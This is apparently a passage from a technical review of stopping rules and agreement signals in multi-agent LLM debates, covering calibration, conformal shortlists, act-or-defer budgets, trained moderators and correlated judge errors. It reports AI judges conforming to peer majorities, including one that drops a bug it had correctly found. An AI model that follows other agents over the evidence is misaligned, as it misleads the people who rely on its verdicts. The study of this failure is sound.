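The past debates used to fit the two distributions determine what the error rates measure. One option, which needs no answer key, is to fit $f_0$ to debates in which the agents disagreed and $f_1$ to debates in which they agreed. The resulting test detects agreement, and its 5% error rate is the chance of mistaking disagreement for agreement.

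The other option is to fit $f_0$ to debates that ended with a wrong answer and $f_1$ to debates that ended with a right one. The error rates then concern whether the answer is right, which is what the user cares about. For example, the five agents judging `last_n` all vote "pass" after Round 1, and any sensible judge would score their agreement near 1. A test calibrated on agreement correctly finds that they agree and returns their verdict, which is wrong. A test calibrated on correctness would not accept the verdict if unanimous panels had often been wrong about similar code. It still couldn't tell this panel from one that had agreed on a right verdict, since both get the same score.

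*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* calibrated its stopping rule against correctness in its test with real models. The agents were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. The paper used 40 questions for calibration and another 200 for testing from each of two benchmarks, MMLU and the grade-school maths set GSM8K.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls per question | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calls per question |
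|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on independent answers | 99.0% | 3.00 | 94.4% | 3.00 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15.00 | 93.8% | 15.00 |
| Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.06 | 94.2% | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the test cut the number of calls by a factor of 3.7 compared with running five rounds. One problem was to count the children in a park with six girls and twice as many boys. All three agents answered 18, and the judge gave a score of 1.00. That score added 266.7 to the running total, which needed to reach only 2.94 for the debate to stop.

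The saving is less impressive compared with the first row. Three agent calls and one judge call make four, so an average of 4.06 means that nearly every debate ended on the independent answers of Round 0. The system was in effect taking a vote and adding a judge call. The drop from 99% to 97% is within sampling error, and chance is the most likely explanation because the two procedures were almost identical.

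On MMLU, the debate ran to the eight-round cap on 99.5% of questions and used twice as many calls as the fixed schedule. The judge's average score was 0.95 for debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended in a right one, so the two fitted distributions were almost the same. Under these distributions, a perfect score of 1.00 adds only about 0.07 to the test's running total, and eight in a row add less than 0.6, so the test could not reach a boundary.

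The paper presents this as a successful diagnosis, with some justification. The fitted distributions showed before the main run that the score carried no information about correctness, so a designer who looked at them could have saved the 32 calls per question. But the test did not stop automatically. It kept adding rounds, when the sensible response to a useless score is to stop collecting it.

The distributions in the worked example come from the paper's simulation of MMLU, where they were chosen to produce a plausible number of rounds. They predict an average of 2.38 rounds, but the real average was 7.99.

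With agents this accurate, 40 calibration questions also produce very few wrong debates, on average 0.4 at 99% accuracy and two or three at 94%. Each debate supplies up to eight scores, but these nearly repeat one another. The GSM8K distribution for wrong debates had a mean of 0.38, which suggests the agents visibly disagreed. If so, the fit included no example of three agents confidently agreeing on a wrong number, and the test would readily accept such a case.

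### A guarantee that holds for one round

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled debates to provide a different guarantee. Its method, split conformal prediction, returns a shortlist of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate.

Each agent states a probability for every option, and the system averages each option's probability across agents. For each calibration debate, it records the average probability of the correct answer. It then sets a cut-off that about 95% of these recorded probabilities exceed. For a new question, the system shortlists every option whose average probability is above the cut-off. If the shortlist has one option, the system returns it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and if it is empty, the question also goes to a person.

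The cut-off in round $t$ is $1-\hat q_t$, where $\hat q_t$ depends on $n$ calibration debates and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$. Each debate has a score in that round, equal to one minus the probability of the correct answer, and $\hat q_t$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. In the last round at $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off was 0.26 for maths questions and 0.003 for law questions. The law cut-off was so low that an average of seven of the ten options stayed on the list.

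The guarantee requires that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions and that the debate procedure stays the same. It holds even when the stated probabilities are inaccurate, because inaccurate probabilities only make the lists longer. It covers only the shortlists, so the single answers the system returns on its own can be wrong more than 5% of the time. It also holds only for a round chosen in advance. A system that stops at the first round with a one-item list has several chances to stop on a wrong answer, and with four rounds at 5% each, the misses could in the worst case add up to 20%. Wang and colleagues claim no guarantee for that adaptive version.

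In their experiment, three models debated 4,158 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, and 586 debates ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The method would have sent 81.9% of those cases to a person because the shortlist had more than one option. It would also have sent 31.9% of the unanimous correct answers. These rates varied by subject. In law, the method would have sent 97.5% of the wrong agreements to a person, but also 95.9% of the right ones. In maths, it would have sent only 11.4% of the wrong ones.

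An ordinary threshold separated right from wrong agreements about as well as conformal prediction did. Accepting an answer only when its average probability reached 0.95 caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements and flagged 26.8% of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds only the guarantee and the shortlist.

### Act or defer within an error budget

*From Debate to Decision* gives no guarantee for its adaptive stopping rule. Much the same team addresses this in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The user sets a budget $\beta$, the largest acceptable probability that the system acts on a question and is wrong. After each round, the system either acts on the leading answer or continues. If it never acts, it defers to a person.

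The method reduces a debate to two numbers per round, the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. This pair is the debate state. (An appendix defines the probabilities as bare vote shares, but three agents can split their votes in only three ways, which is too coarse for the reported results.) For a new debate, the system looks up the $k$ labelled debates with the most similar states in the same round and takes the share $\hat q_{t,k}$ whose leading answer was right. It then subtracts two safety margins:

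$$L_t = \max_{k}\left[\hat q_{t,k} - b_{t,k} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(T\,|\mathcal K|/\delta)}{2k}}\,\right].$$

The term $b_{t,k}$ allows for differences between the new debate and its neighbours. The square root allows for chance variation in a sample of $k$ neighbours, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $|\mathcal K|$ is the number of neighbourhood sizes the system tries. The experiments used four rounds and three sizes (128, 256 and 512). A larger $k$ reduces the square root but brings in less similar debates, which increases $b_{t,k}$, so the system uses the size that gives the highest bound.

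The budget has three parts, $\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon$:

- $\delta$, set to 0.03, covers the chance that the bound is too high because of an unlucky sample.
- $\varepsilon$, set to 0.02, covers what the system loses by reducing a whole debate to two numbers.
- $\alpha$ is the remainder, and the system acts once $L_t \geq 1-\alpha$.

Suppose 95% of the 512 nearest debates were right. The typical allowance for dissimilarity at that size was 0.12 on MMLU-Pro, and the allowance for luck is 0.077. Subtracting both from 0.95 gives a bound of about 0.75. With a budget of 0.38, $\alpha$ is 0.33, and the system acts because the bound exceeds $1-\alpha = 0.67$. With a budget of 0.15, the bound would have to reach 0.90, so the debate continues.

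The formula also limits how small a usable budget can be. Even if all 512 neighbours were right and exactly like the new debate, the bound would be only 0.92. A budget of 0.10 requires 0.95, so the system can never act at that budget, and in the experiments it never did. Reaching 0.95 would take about 1,200 such neighbours.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that calibration data can't fully test. Past and new questions must come from the same source, $b_{t,k}$ must be large enough, and the two numbers must capture nearly everything in the debate that bears on correctness. Wang and colleagues checked the last assumption by comparing the two-number state with a four-number one, and found almost no difference where the system acted. But the two extra numbers, the runner-up's probability and the entropy, are calculated from the same averaged probabilities, so the check can't detect relevant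 information in the arguments, such as whether an agent gave a reason for changing its answer.

The team used the same three models as before (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Error if the system always answers after the last round | Budget | Share acted on | Accuracy when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
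| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% |

The accuracy figures are good, but the guarantee is weak. Every budget is larger than the error rate of a system that answers everything without deferring, so that system would satisfy the guarantee too. Wang and colleagues stress that the method used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the four benchmarks with enough data, but they had picked each budget on training data so that the method would use at most 10%.

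They also tried fixed budgets. With a budget of 0.15, the method acted on 74.9% of BIG-Bench Hard questions with 98.5% accuracy and on 29.8% of MMLU-Pro questions with 98.0% accuracy, and it deferred on the rest. MMLU-Pro at 0.15 is the only one of these fixed-budget results in which the method acted when the budget was below the final-round error, which was 0.157 on that benchmark.

Setting budgets in proportion to a task's error rate can make the system defer more often on subjects where the agents are more reliable. When the team applied the MMLU-Pro setting subject by subject, law received a budget of 0.80, and the system acted on 74.3% of the law questions with 73.0% accuracy. Maths, where the agents were most reliable, received a budget of 0.14, and the system deferred on every question.

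As with the shortlists, a plain confidence threshold matched the method to within 0.4 points of accuracy when tuned to act on about the same share of questions. A small trained classifier did 1.6 points better on LogiQA. Wang and colleagues concede this and argue that the method is valuable because it fixes the operating point in advance from a stated budget. That would help a deployment with a budget of, say, 2%, but the method can't yet act at that level.

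### Training a model to decide

*Meta-Moderator* uses a trained model, rather than a formula, to determine when to stop a debate. The model's only inputs are the question and the agents' current responses. Its training set came from debates between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K and 500 MMLU questions.

Training used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The moderator gets one point for output in the right format and another for stopping when at least one debater has the correct answer, or continuing when neither does. It gets a third point if it stops and the final answer is correct. Only the reward uses the answer key, so the trained model works without one.

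The second part rewards stopping while the debaters still disagree, provided one of them is right. For `last_n`, it would favour stopping at Round 0, when only two of the five agents had the correct verdict. Stopping there helps only if the moderator can then recognise the better argument. The reward also doesn't depend on whether another round would help, since "continue" is rewarded whenever both debaters are wrong, even if they will never improve.

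This helps to explain the ablation, which separates deciding when to stop from choosing the answer. On GSM8K and MMLU, as reported above, the trained stopping decision did worse with a majority vote than three fixed rounds did with the trained choice of answer. On the three benchmarks that were not part of the training, the pattern is different:

| Variant (Llama-3.1-8B) | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA |
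|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model stops and picks the answer | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% |
| Three fixed rounds, trained model picks | 24.1% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| Trained model stops, majority vote picks | 24.1% | 29.4% | 66.2% |
| Trained model stops, untrained judge picks | 27.7% | 33.6% | 66.8% |

AMC and MATH500 contain competition maths problems. On AMC, which has only 83 problems, an untrained judge did as well as the full system once the trained model had decided when to stop. On MATH500 and StrategyQA, both variants with trained stopping beat the variant trained only to choose the answer. Stopping and choosing seem to depend on each other. For example, if a model has been trained to stop when two debaters are split, a majority vote between them produces a tie.

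On MMLU, the trained moderator did better than the untrained one because it missed fewer of the correct answers that came up in debate. With the untrained moderator, a correct answer appeared on 385 of 500 questions, but the moderator failed to return it on 77, leaving 308 correct. With the trained moderator, a correct answer appeared on only 351 questions, probably because debates ended sooner, but the moderator failed to return it on just 15, leaving 336 correct.

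The trained moderator also used fewer tokens than debate with a majority vote, 4,018 per MMLU question against 13,223. A single Llama agent reasoning step by step used 485 tokens and answered 62.6% correctly, compared with 67.2% for the full system. On GSM8K, the single agent was only 0.4 points behind and used about a tenth of the tokens.

The moderator doesn't output a probability that its answer is right, and it can't defer. Anyone who wants its error rate has to run it on a separate labelled set and count its wrong answers.

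### What calibration takes in practice

The number of labelled debates needed depends on what they are used for. The first three rows of this table follow from standard statistics, and the last two from the experiments above.

| Purpose | Labelled debates needed |
|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong | 59 accepted, none of them wrong |
| The same for 1% | 299 accepted, none of them wrong |
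| Collect 50 wrong debates to fit $f_0$ when the agents are 94% accurate | About 830 |
| Use act-or-defer with a budget of 0.15 on MMLU-Pro | About 2,700 |
| Train a moderator | Debates on 1,000 questions |

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* recommends calibrating on 50 to 100 debates for each kind of task. That may be enough to tell agreement from disagreement. Calibrating against correctness is limited by the number of debates that end in a wrong answer, and strong agents produce few of those. Choosing harder questions produces more, but it also changes the mix of questions, so error rates measured on that set don't carry over to ordinary questions. Act-or-defer needs the most labelled debates. With 1,329 it acted on 0.1% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and with 2,659 it acted on 23.9%.

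A designer should first compare the scores of right and wrong debates among those that ended in agreement. If the two groups look alike, as they did on MMLU, no choice of boundaries will help, and the designer needs a different signal or a short fixed schedule. If they differ, the designer should test the rule on labelled debates that weren't used to set it, with the same early stops and cap it will have in use. The test should also include a plain vote over independent answers for comparison and break down the results by type of question, because a good average can hide poor results in a subject like law.

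A calibration holds only for the models, prompts, judge and mix of questions used to make it, so changing any of them requires a new calibration. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* also suggests recalibrating when the share of debates that reach consensus drifts by more than five percentage points. With 100 debates, a share of 75% often moves that much by chance, so the comparison needs closer to 1,000 debates. The consensus rate can also stay constant while the agents agree on wrong answers more often, and only newly labeled answers would reveal that. Checking a random sample of accepted answers every month is slower than watching the consensus rate, but it measures the error directly.

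## Why low verdict entropy does not show that agreement is sound

A calibrated threshold estimates how often debates with a similar vote have ended in a wrong answer. It can't explain why the agents in a particular debate agreed, and neither can any other number calculated from the votes alone. The argument takes three steps:

1. Verdict entropy depends only on the vote shares. The formula adds up the same terms whichever answer each share belongs to, so swapping the names of the answers leaves the result unchanged. Five votes for "pass" and five votes for "fail" both give an entropy of zero, though one of those verdicts must be wrong.
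2. The vote history of a debate is the full record of which agent gave which verdict in which round. Two debates with the same vote history have the same entropy, the same margin and the same number of flips in every round.
3. The same vote history can have different causes. A measure whose only input is the vote history returns the same value for all of them, so it cannot identify the cause.

### One vote history, two causes

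Suppose the Round 0 vote on `last_n` had gone the other way, with agents A, B and C voting "fail" and D and E voting "pass". In one version of the debate, A writes that `last_n([4, 7, 9], 0)` returns the whole list. D and E work through the call, find that A is right and change to "fail". In another version, D and E ignore the code and change to "fail" because three of the five agents voted that way.

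| | Persuaded by the failing test | Persuaded by the vote count |
|---|---|---|
| **Round 0** | 3 to 2 for "fail" | 3 to 2 for "fail" |
| **Round 1** | 5 to 0 for "fail" | 5 to 0 for "fail" |
| **Entropy** | 0.97 bits, then 0 | 0.97 bits, then 0 |
| **Flips** | D and E | D and E |
| **If the majority had been wrong** | D and E would have had no failing test to accept | D and E would have followed it anyway |

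The verdict is correct in both versions, so even checking it against an answer key would not distinguish them. The difference appears on other functions, because agents that follow the count also follow wrong majorities. D and E followed a wrong majority in the original example, where the entropy values were the same as here.

Statisticians who study social networks have a similar problem. Friends often behave alike, either because they influence each other or because similar people become friends. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observations of behavior generally cannot separate these two causes without strong assumptions. Language models can also be similar before a debate begins, so two of them may reach the same verdict without influencing each other. But influence is easier to test for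 in a debate than in a friendship, because a researcher can rerun the debate without the peers.

Entropy also ignores which answer won the vote, which can be useful information. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) had seven models independently judge 3,241 programs and gives separate error rates for correct and faulty programs. Those rates imply that a 4–3 vote for "pass" was wrong about 18% of the time and a 4–3 vote for "fail" about 73% of the time. Both votes have an entropy of 0.99 bits, but reversing every 4–3 "fail" would have made the verdicts more accurate. In one 4–3 "fail", the program correctly used the formula $18 \times 10^{n-2}$ to count the $n$-digit numbers that start or end with 1. Four of the seven judges rejected it, one of them after making a mistake in deriving the formula.

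### When low entropy is still evidence

The argument so far is about identifying the cause in a single debate. Across many debates, low entropy can still predict a correct answer if right and wrong agreement arise at different rates. Let $L$ stand for a debate ending with entropy below the threshold. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the leading answer is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid L)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid L)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(L\mid\text{right})}{P(L\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

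The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It equals one when low entropy is equally common among right and wrong answers, in which case observing low entropy does not change the odds.

For judges that vote independently, the ratio can be well above one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The panel's majority was right on 720 items and wrong on 280. The panel was unanimous on 290 of the items it got right (40%) and 29 of those it got wrong (10%), a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Unanimity therefore raised the odds of a right answer from 2.6:1 to 10:1.

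Accuracy also fell as the votes spread out, though not in step with entropy. Kohli reports accuracy at each entropy level, and each of these levels corresponds to one split of the nine votes:

| Split of nine votes | Entropy (bits) | Items | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 0 | 319 | 90.9% |
| 8–1 | 0.50 | 178 | 78.7% |
| 7–2 | 0.76 | 132 | 62.9% |
| 6–3 | 0.92 | 144 | 64.6% |
| 7–1–1 | 0.99 | 27 | 74.1% |
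| 5–4 | 0.99 | 116 | 46.6% |
| 6–2–1 | 1.22 | 32 | 46.9% |

The 7–1–1 and 5–4 splits have nearly the same entropy, but their accuracy differs by 27 points. The 7–1–1 row has only 27 items, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is what we would expect from the margins.

Independent agreement is informative in other panels too. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded a vision model's answers against a reference answer. Their majority matched the human verdict on 99.1% of the unanimous cases and 94.8% of the split ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the share of independently trained models that agree as a confidence score for deciding when to abstain.

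The speed of agreement can also be a signal. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran debates among open models on eight datasets. Debates that ended after one round gave the right answer 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer ones. The likelihood ratio is about 3.7. The agents didn't see each other's responses until the second round, so those that agreed in the first had answered independently. Much of the difference probably comes from task difficulty, since the pooled data include tasks on which the agents were right less than a fifth of the time.

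Comparing debates on the same question removes that problem. Pitre and colleagues collected 152 pairs of debates, each with one right and one wrong debate on the same question. A model that annotated the debates without knowing their outcomes found premature consensus in 134 of the 304, nearly as often in the right ones as in the wrong ones. In their broader comparison, which did not match questions, premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The matched result suggests that premature consensus is a poor predictor of whether the answer to a given question is right, although two runs of the annotator agreed on only 81% of the debates.

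The prior odds and the likelihood ratio can both vary by subject. When Wang and colleagues tested a rule that ended exam-question debates at unanimity, the accuracy of its early stops ranged from 67.9% to 94.9% across domains. A single estimate of how far to trust unanimity would therefore be wrong for most domains.

### What a vote adds when an agent follows the others

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when one more agreeing opinion counts as evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who learns that two experts, $X$ and $Y$, both believe a hypothesis $H$. The likelihood ratio for the pair is

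$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for the event that each expert believes $H$. If $Y$ is just as likely to follow $X$ when $H$ is false as when it is true, the second fraction is one and $Y$'s opinion adds nothing. This holds even if $Y$ follows $X$ only 40% of the time. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

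If five agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors and even prior odds, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$. A 3–2 vote leaves one net vote, so the majority has a 70% chance of being right. If the other two agents then join the majority, and would have done so whether or not it was right, the chance is still 70%. Someone who treated the final 5–0 vote as five independent opinions would calculate odds of 69 to 1, or a 98.6% chance.

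An agent's vote can meet Goldman's condition, and so add evidence, even if a peer influenced it. If the agent looks for objections to the peer's reason and agrees only when it finds none, it may well agree more often when the peer is right than when the peer is wrong.

A debate can also push the ratio towards one by making everyone agree. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94% to 99% of initially split groups were unanimous by the twelfth round, and the groups that ended up wrong had most often started with a wrong majority. If nearly all debates end in unanimity, whether right or wrong, unanimity doesn't help tell them apart. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the decisions of AI agents, includes as a design rule the modeling assumption that convergence among correlated models is close to uninformative without other support, such as outside adjudication. The results for independent panels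 show that this rule would be too pessimistic for first votes.

### Unanimity, stability and agreement scores

Unanimity is zero entropy, so it has the same weakness. The margin between the two leading answers is also calculated from the votes alone, so the same votes give the same margin, whatever produced them.

Stability measures show whether agents are still changing their answers, but not why they stopped. Both versions of the `last_n` debate above have the same flips, so they get the same stability score. Counting the correct judges after each round doesn't show why the agents stopped either.

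A judge model that scores agreement from the agents' messages has more information. It could detect that one message contains a failing test and another only mentions the vote. But if it is instructed to rate how closely the positions match, it should give both versions a high score. In the calibration test on MMLU, such scores were about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* lists fast agreement on a confident but wrong answer among the failures it expects. To remedy this, it suggests a judge that checks whether the agreed claim is defensible, which would measure something other than agreement.

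Statistics that correct for chance agreement don't solve the problem either. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labeled the kinds of failure students showed in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. The two human raters had scored about 0.59 with each other before they settled their differences, so some labels were debatable. Even so, the models' high agreement made their labels look more reliable than the comparison with people justifies.

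Averaging the agents' stated confidence has a similar problem. In the debates of Pitre and colleagues, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the final answer was wrong and by 5.5 when it was right. Agents that ended with a wrong answer were still close to 90% confident.

### Seven judges and 600 programs

The seven judges in Shu's debate study assessed 600 solutions that seven other models had written for standard programming problems. A full set of tests established whether each solution was correct, but the judges never saw any test results.

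In each of the three rounds after Round 0, a judge saw the other six verdicts, in random order and without names, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each peer. Some replies contained no readable verdict, and Shu dropped a program as soon as this happened with any judge. The main results cover the 291 programs that remained through all the rounds:

| Round | Unanimous | Decided by one vote | Majority right |
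|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% | 10 programs | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 programs | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 92.4% |

The majority was wrong on 24 programs in Round 0 and on 22 after Round 3, a gain of two programs. The vote was unanimous on 8 of the 24 programs it got wrong in Round 0, and on all 22 after Round 3.

When a majority of a judge's peers agreed on a verdict, 96.3% of the flips in the first exchange were towards that verdict. One judge correctly spotted a bug but then switched to the majority's verdict, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

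That example makes conformity look like the main cause, but the controls complicate the picture. Shu repeated the first exchange under three other conditions, starting from the same Round 0 votes. On the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every condition, the results were:

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous | Share of the full exchange's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0, before any second vote | 43.2% | n/a |
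| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| No peers, only a request for a second careful look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the rise occurred without any peers. Hao and colleagues also found that agents change answers when they reconsider alone. The near-unanimity after a debate may therefore come more from reconsidering than from persuasion or pressure, and entropy would be equally low in all three cases. The percentages in the table can't be added up as shares of separate causes, because a judge that changes its verdict alone might also have changed it under pressure.

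Showing the peers' reasons raised unanimity by 4.3 points over showing their verdicts alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). The judges saw only short excerpts, so fuller arguments might have a larger effect. Some of the increase may also be due to the longer prompt rather than the reasons.

Shu's test with random verdicts mostly shows that judges that changed their verdicts moved towards accepting the program. Shu reports that 89.5% of flips followed the random majority on display, and concludes that the judges followed the random verdicts whichever way they leaned. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so about 99% of the six-vote majorities would have been "correct" too. Measuring which way judges flip when they see no peer verdicts would show how much of the movement was due to the random ones.

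Shu also tested how the loss of disagreement affects an outside check. The check ran a fixed fifth of each program's tests, and its result replaced one judge's vote. A single replacement can change a seven-vote majority only when the split is 4–3. Shu tried replacing each of the seven votes on all 291 programs, for 2,037 cases per round. The check changed the majority in eight cases in Round 0, always from wrong to right, and in none in the later rounds.

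Those eight cases come from only two programs, because replacing any of the four majority votes on each program had the same effect. In the larger study without debate, Shu let the check overrule the majority on every 4–3 vote, and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%. Using the check alone would have raised it to 87.6%. The check had an advantage, because its tests were part of the full set that defined the right answer. The finding that the check had no effect after a debate applies to replacing a single vote. A system that gives the tests priority over the judges can still act on a failed test after a unanimous "pass".

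### How much of a warning the debate erased

On the 291 programs, split votes were a weak warning of error even before the debate. Shu argues that debate destroys a useful warning, because two thirds of the panel's errors were visible as split votes at first and none were by the end. But the panel split on 60% of all programs (176 of 291), nearly as often as it split on the programs it got wrong (16 of 24, or 67%). The majority was wrong on 9% of the split programs and 7% of the unanimous ones. A reviewer who checked every split vote would therefore have caught only slightly more errors than one who checked the same number of programs at random.

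In the full batch of 600 programs, a one-vote margin in Round 0 was a stronger signal of error. The majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs decided by one vote, compared with 85.5% of the rest. A one-vote margin was therefore a good reason to re-examine a program, but only 10 of those 98 were still in the study at the end.

This happened because unreadable replies were much more common on contested programs. Of the 277 programs dropped after the first exchange, 31.1% had been one-vote decisions in Round 0, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The Round 0 majority had been right on 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of these drops. Without it, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% after one exchange, so the rise doesn't depend on that judge.

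The study therefore shows that disagreement vanishes on programs that were mostly easy for the panel. It provides much less evidence about the contested programs, where disagreement was most useful. A small replication on 141 competition maths problems points the same way as the main result. After one exchange, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

Likelihood ratios put the weak Round 0 signal in this cohort next to the stronger ones from other panels. The counts in this table follow from the percentages in the studies:

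| Panel | Right answers with unanimity | Wrong answers with unanimity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, independent votes | 290 of 720 | 29 of 280 | 3.9 |
| *Composition, Not Conversation*, grading with a reference | 110 of 384 | 1 of 16 | 4.6 |
| Shu, Round 0 of the 291 programs | 107 of 267 | 8 of 24 | 1.2 |
| Shu, Round 3 of the same programs | 267 of 269 | 22 of 22 | 0.99 |

The 4.6 figure depends on a single unanimous error, so it could easily have been half or twice that. In Shu's cohort, the ratio fell from slightly informative to uninformative. The debate removes the disagreement only from the later votes, so a system that stores the Round 0 votes can still use whatever signal they had.

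### Correlated errors and effective votes

Even before a debate, agreement is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The effective number of votes expresses this as a count of independent judges. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. If each vote has variance $v$, the average of $k$ independent votes has variance $v/k$. Correlation between the votes raises it to $v\,(1+(k-1)\bar\phi)/k$. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have this variance. It is $k$ when the votes are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated.

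Kohli recorded whether each of the nine judges was wrong on each item. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, which gives $9/(1+8\times 0.391) \approx 2.18$ effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and adding more than nine with the same correlation would not help much, because the formula levels off at $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$.

The judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that the rate would have been about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. The panel scored 72.0%, while its best member scored 71.8% alone. A simulated panel whose judges had the same individual error rates but made independent mistakes scored roughly 94%.

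Item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explains only a small part of the correlation between the judges' errors. Every judge is more likely to fail on hard items, so Kohli tested the effect of difficulty by shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Some of the errors are open to dispute, since an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer on the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong.

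Mixing providers helped little, since judges from the same family had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than judges from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different providers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the effective number of votes, to 1.94. Shu's seven judges had 2.61 effective votes on code before any exchange.

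*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much broader survey, points to the same problem. It compared the answers of 71 models on four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a harder set of questions, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Even unrelated models would agree on some wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. The models in the survey are now old, but if that trend has continued, panels of stronger models may have fewer visible disagreements and share a larger proportion of their errors.

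Shared errors also limit how certain agreeing votes can make us, however many there are. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a police line-up. In its model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are so badly run that every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each further witness who agrees lowers it, because a long run of identical answers is more likely in a faulty line-up than in a fair one.

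A misconception that all the models share, such as overlooking that `-0` equals `0` in `last_n`, has the same effect as the faulty line-up. In Kohli's data, unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than 8–1 verdicts, so full agreement still justified more confidence. But unanimous verdicts were only about 91% accurate, far below what nine independent votes would give.

The effective number is an average over all items, so it may not reflect evidence that matters on only a few of them. When Shu replaced a randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of the partial tests, the effective number fell only from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose by 1.8 points, all of it on 4–3 votes. After a debate, the average correlation also includes whatever the agents copied from one another. If every debate ends in unanimity and some of the answers are wrong, all the agents make the same errors, so $\bar\phi$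 is 1 and the panel has one effective vote, whatever its size.

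## Using control runs to separate conformity from reconsideration and persuasion

The same votes in a debate can result from conformity, reconsideration or persuasion. To tell these apart, a researcher can rerun the agents under different conditions and see which conditions change the answers. This requires only the saved Round 0 answers and some extra model calls.

### The three runs

1. Run Round 0 as usual and save every agent's answer.
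2. Give each agent the question and its own saved answer, show it nothing from its peers, and ask it to reconsider. This is the no-peer control.
3. Starting again from the saved answer, make a fresh call that also shows the peers' Round 0 verdicts.
4. Make another fresh call that shows the peers' verdicts and their reasons, as in an ordinary debate.

The rest of the prompt, including the request to reconsider, stays the same in all three runs.

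| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No peers against Round 0 | Reconsidering, plus chance variation between two calls |
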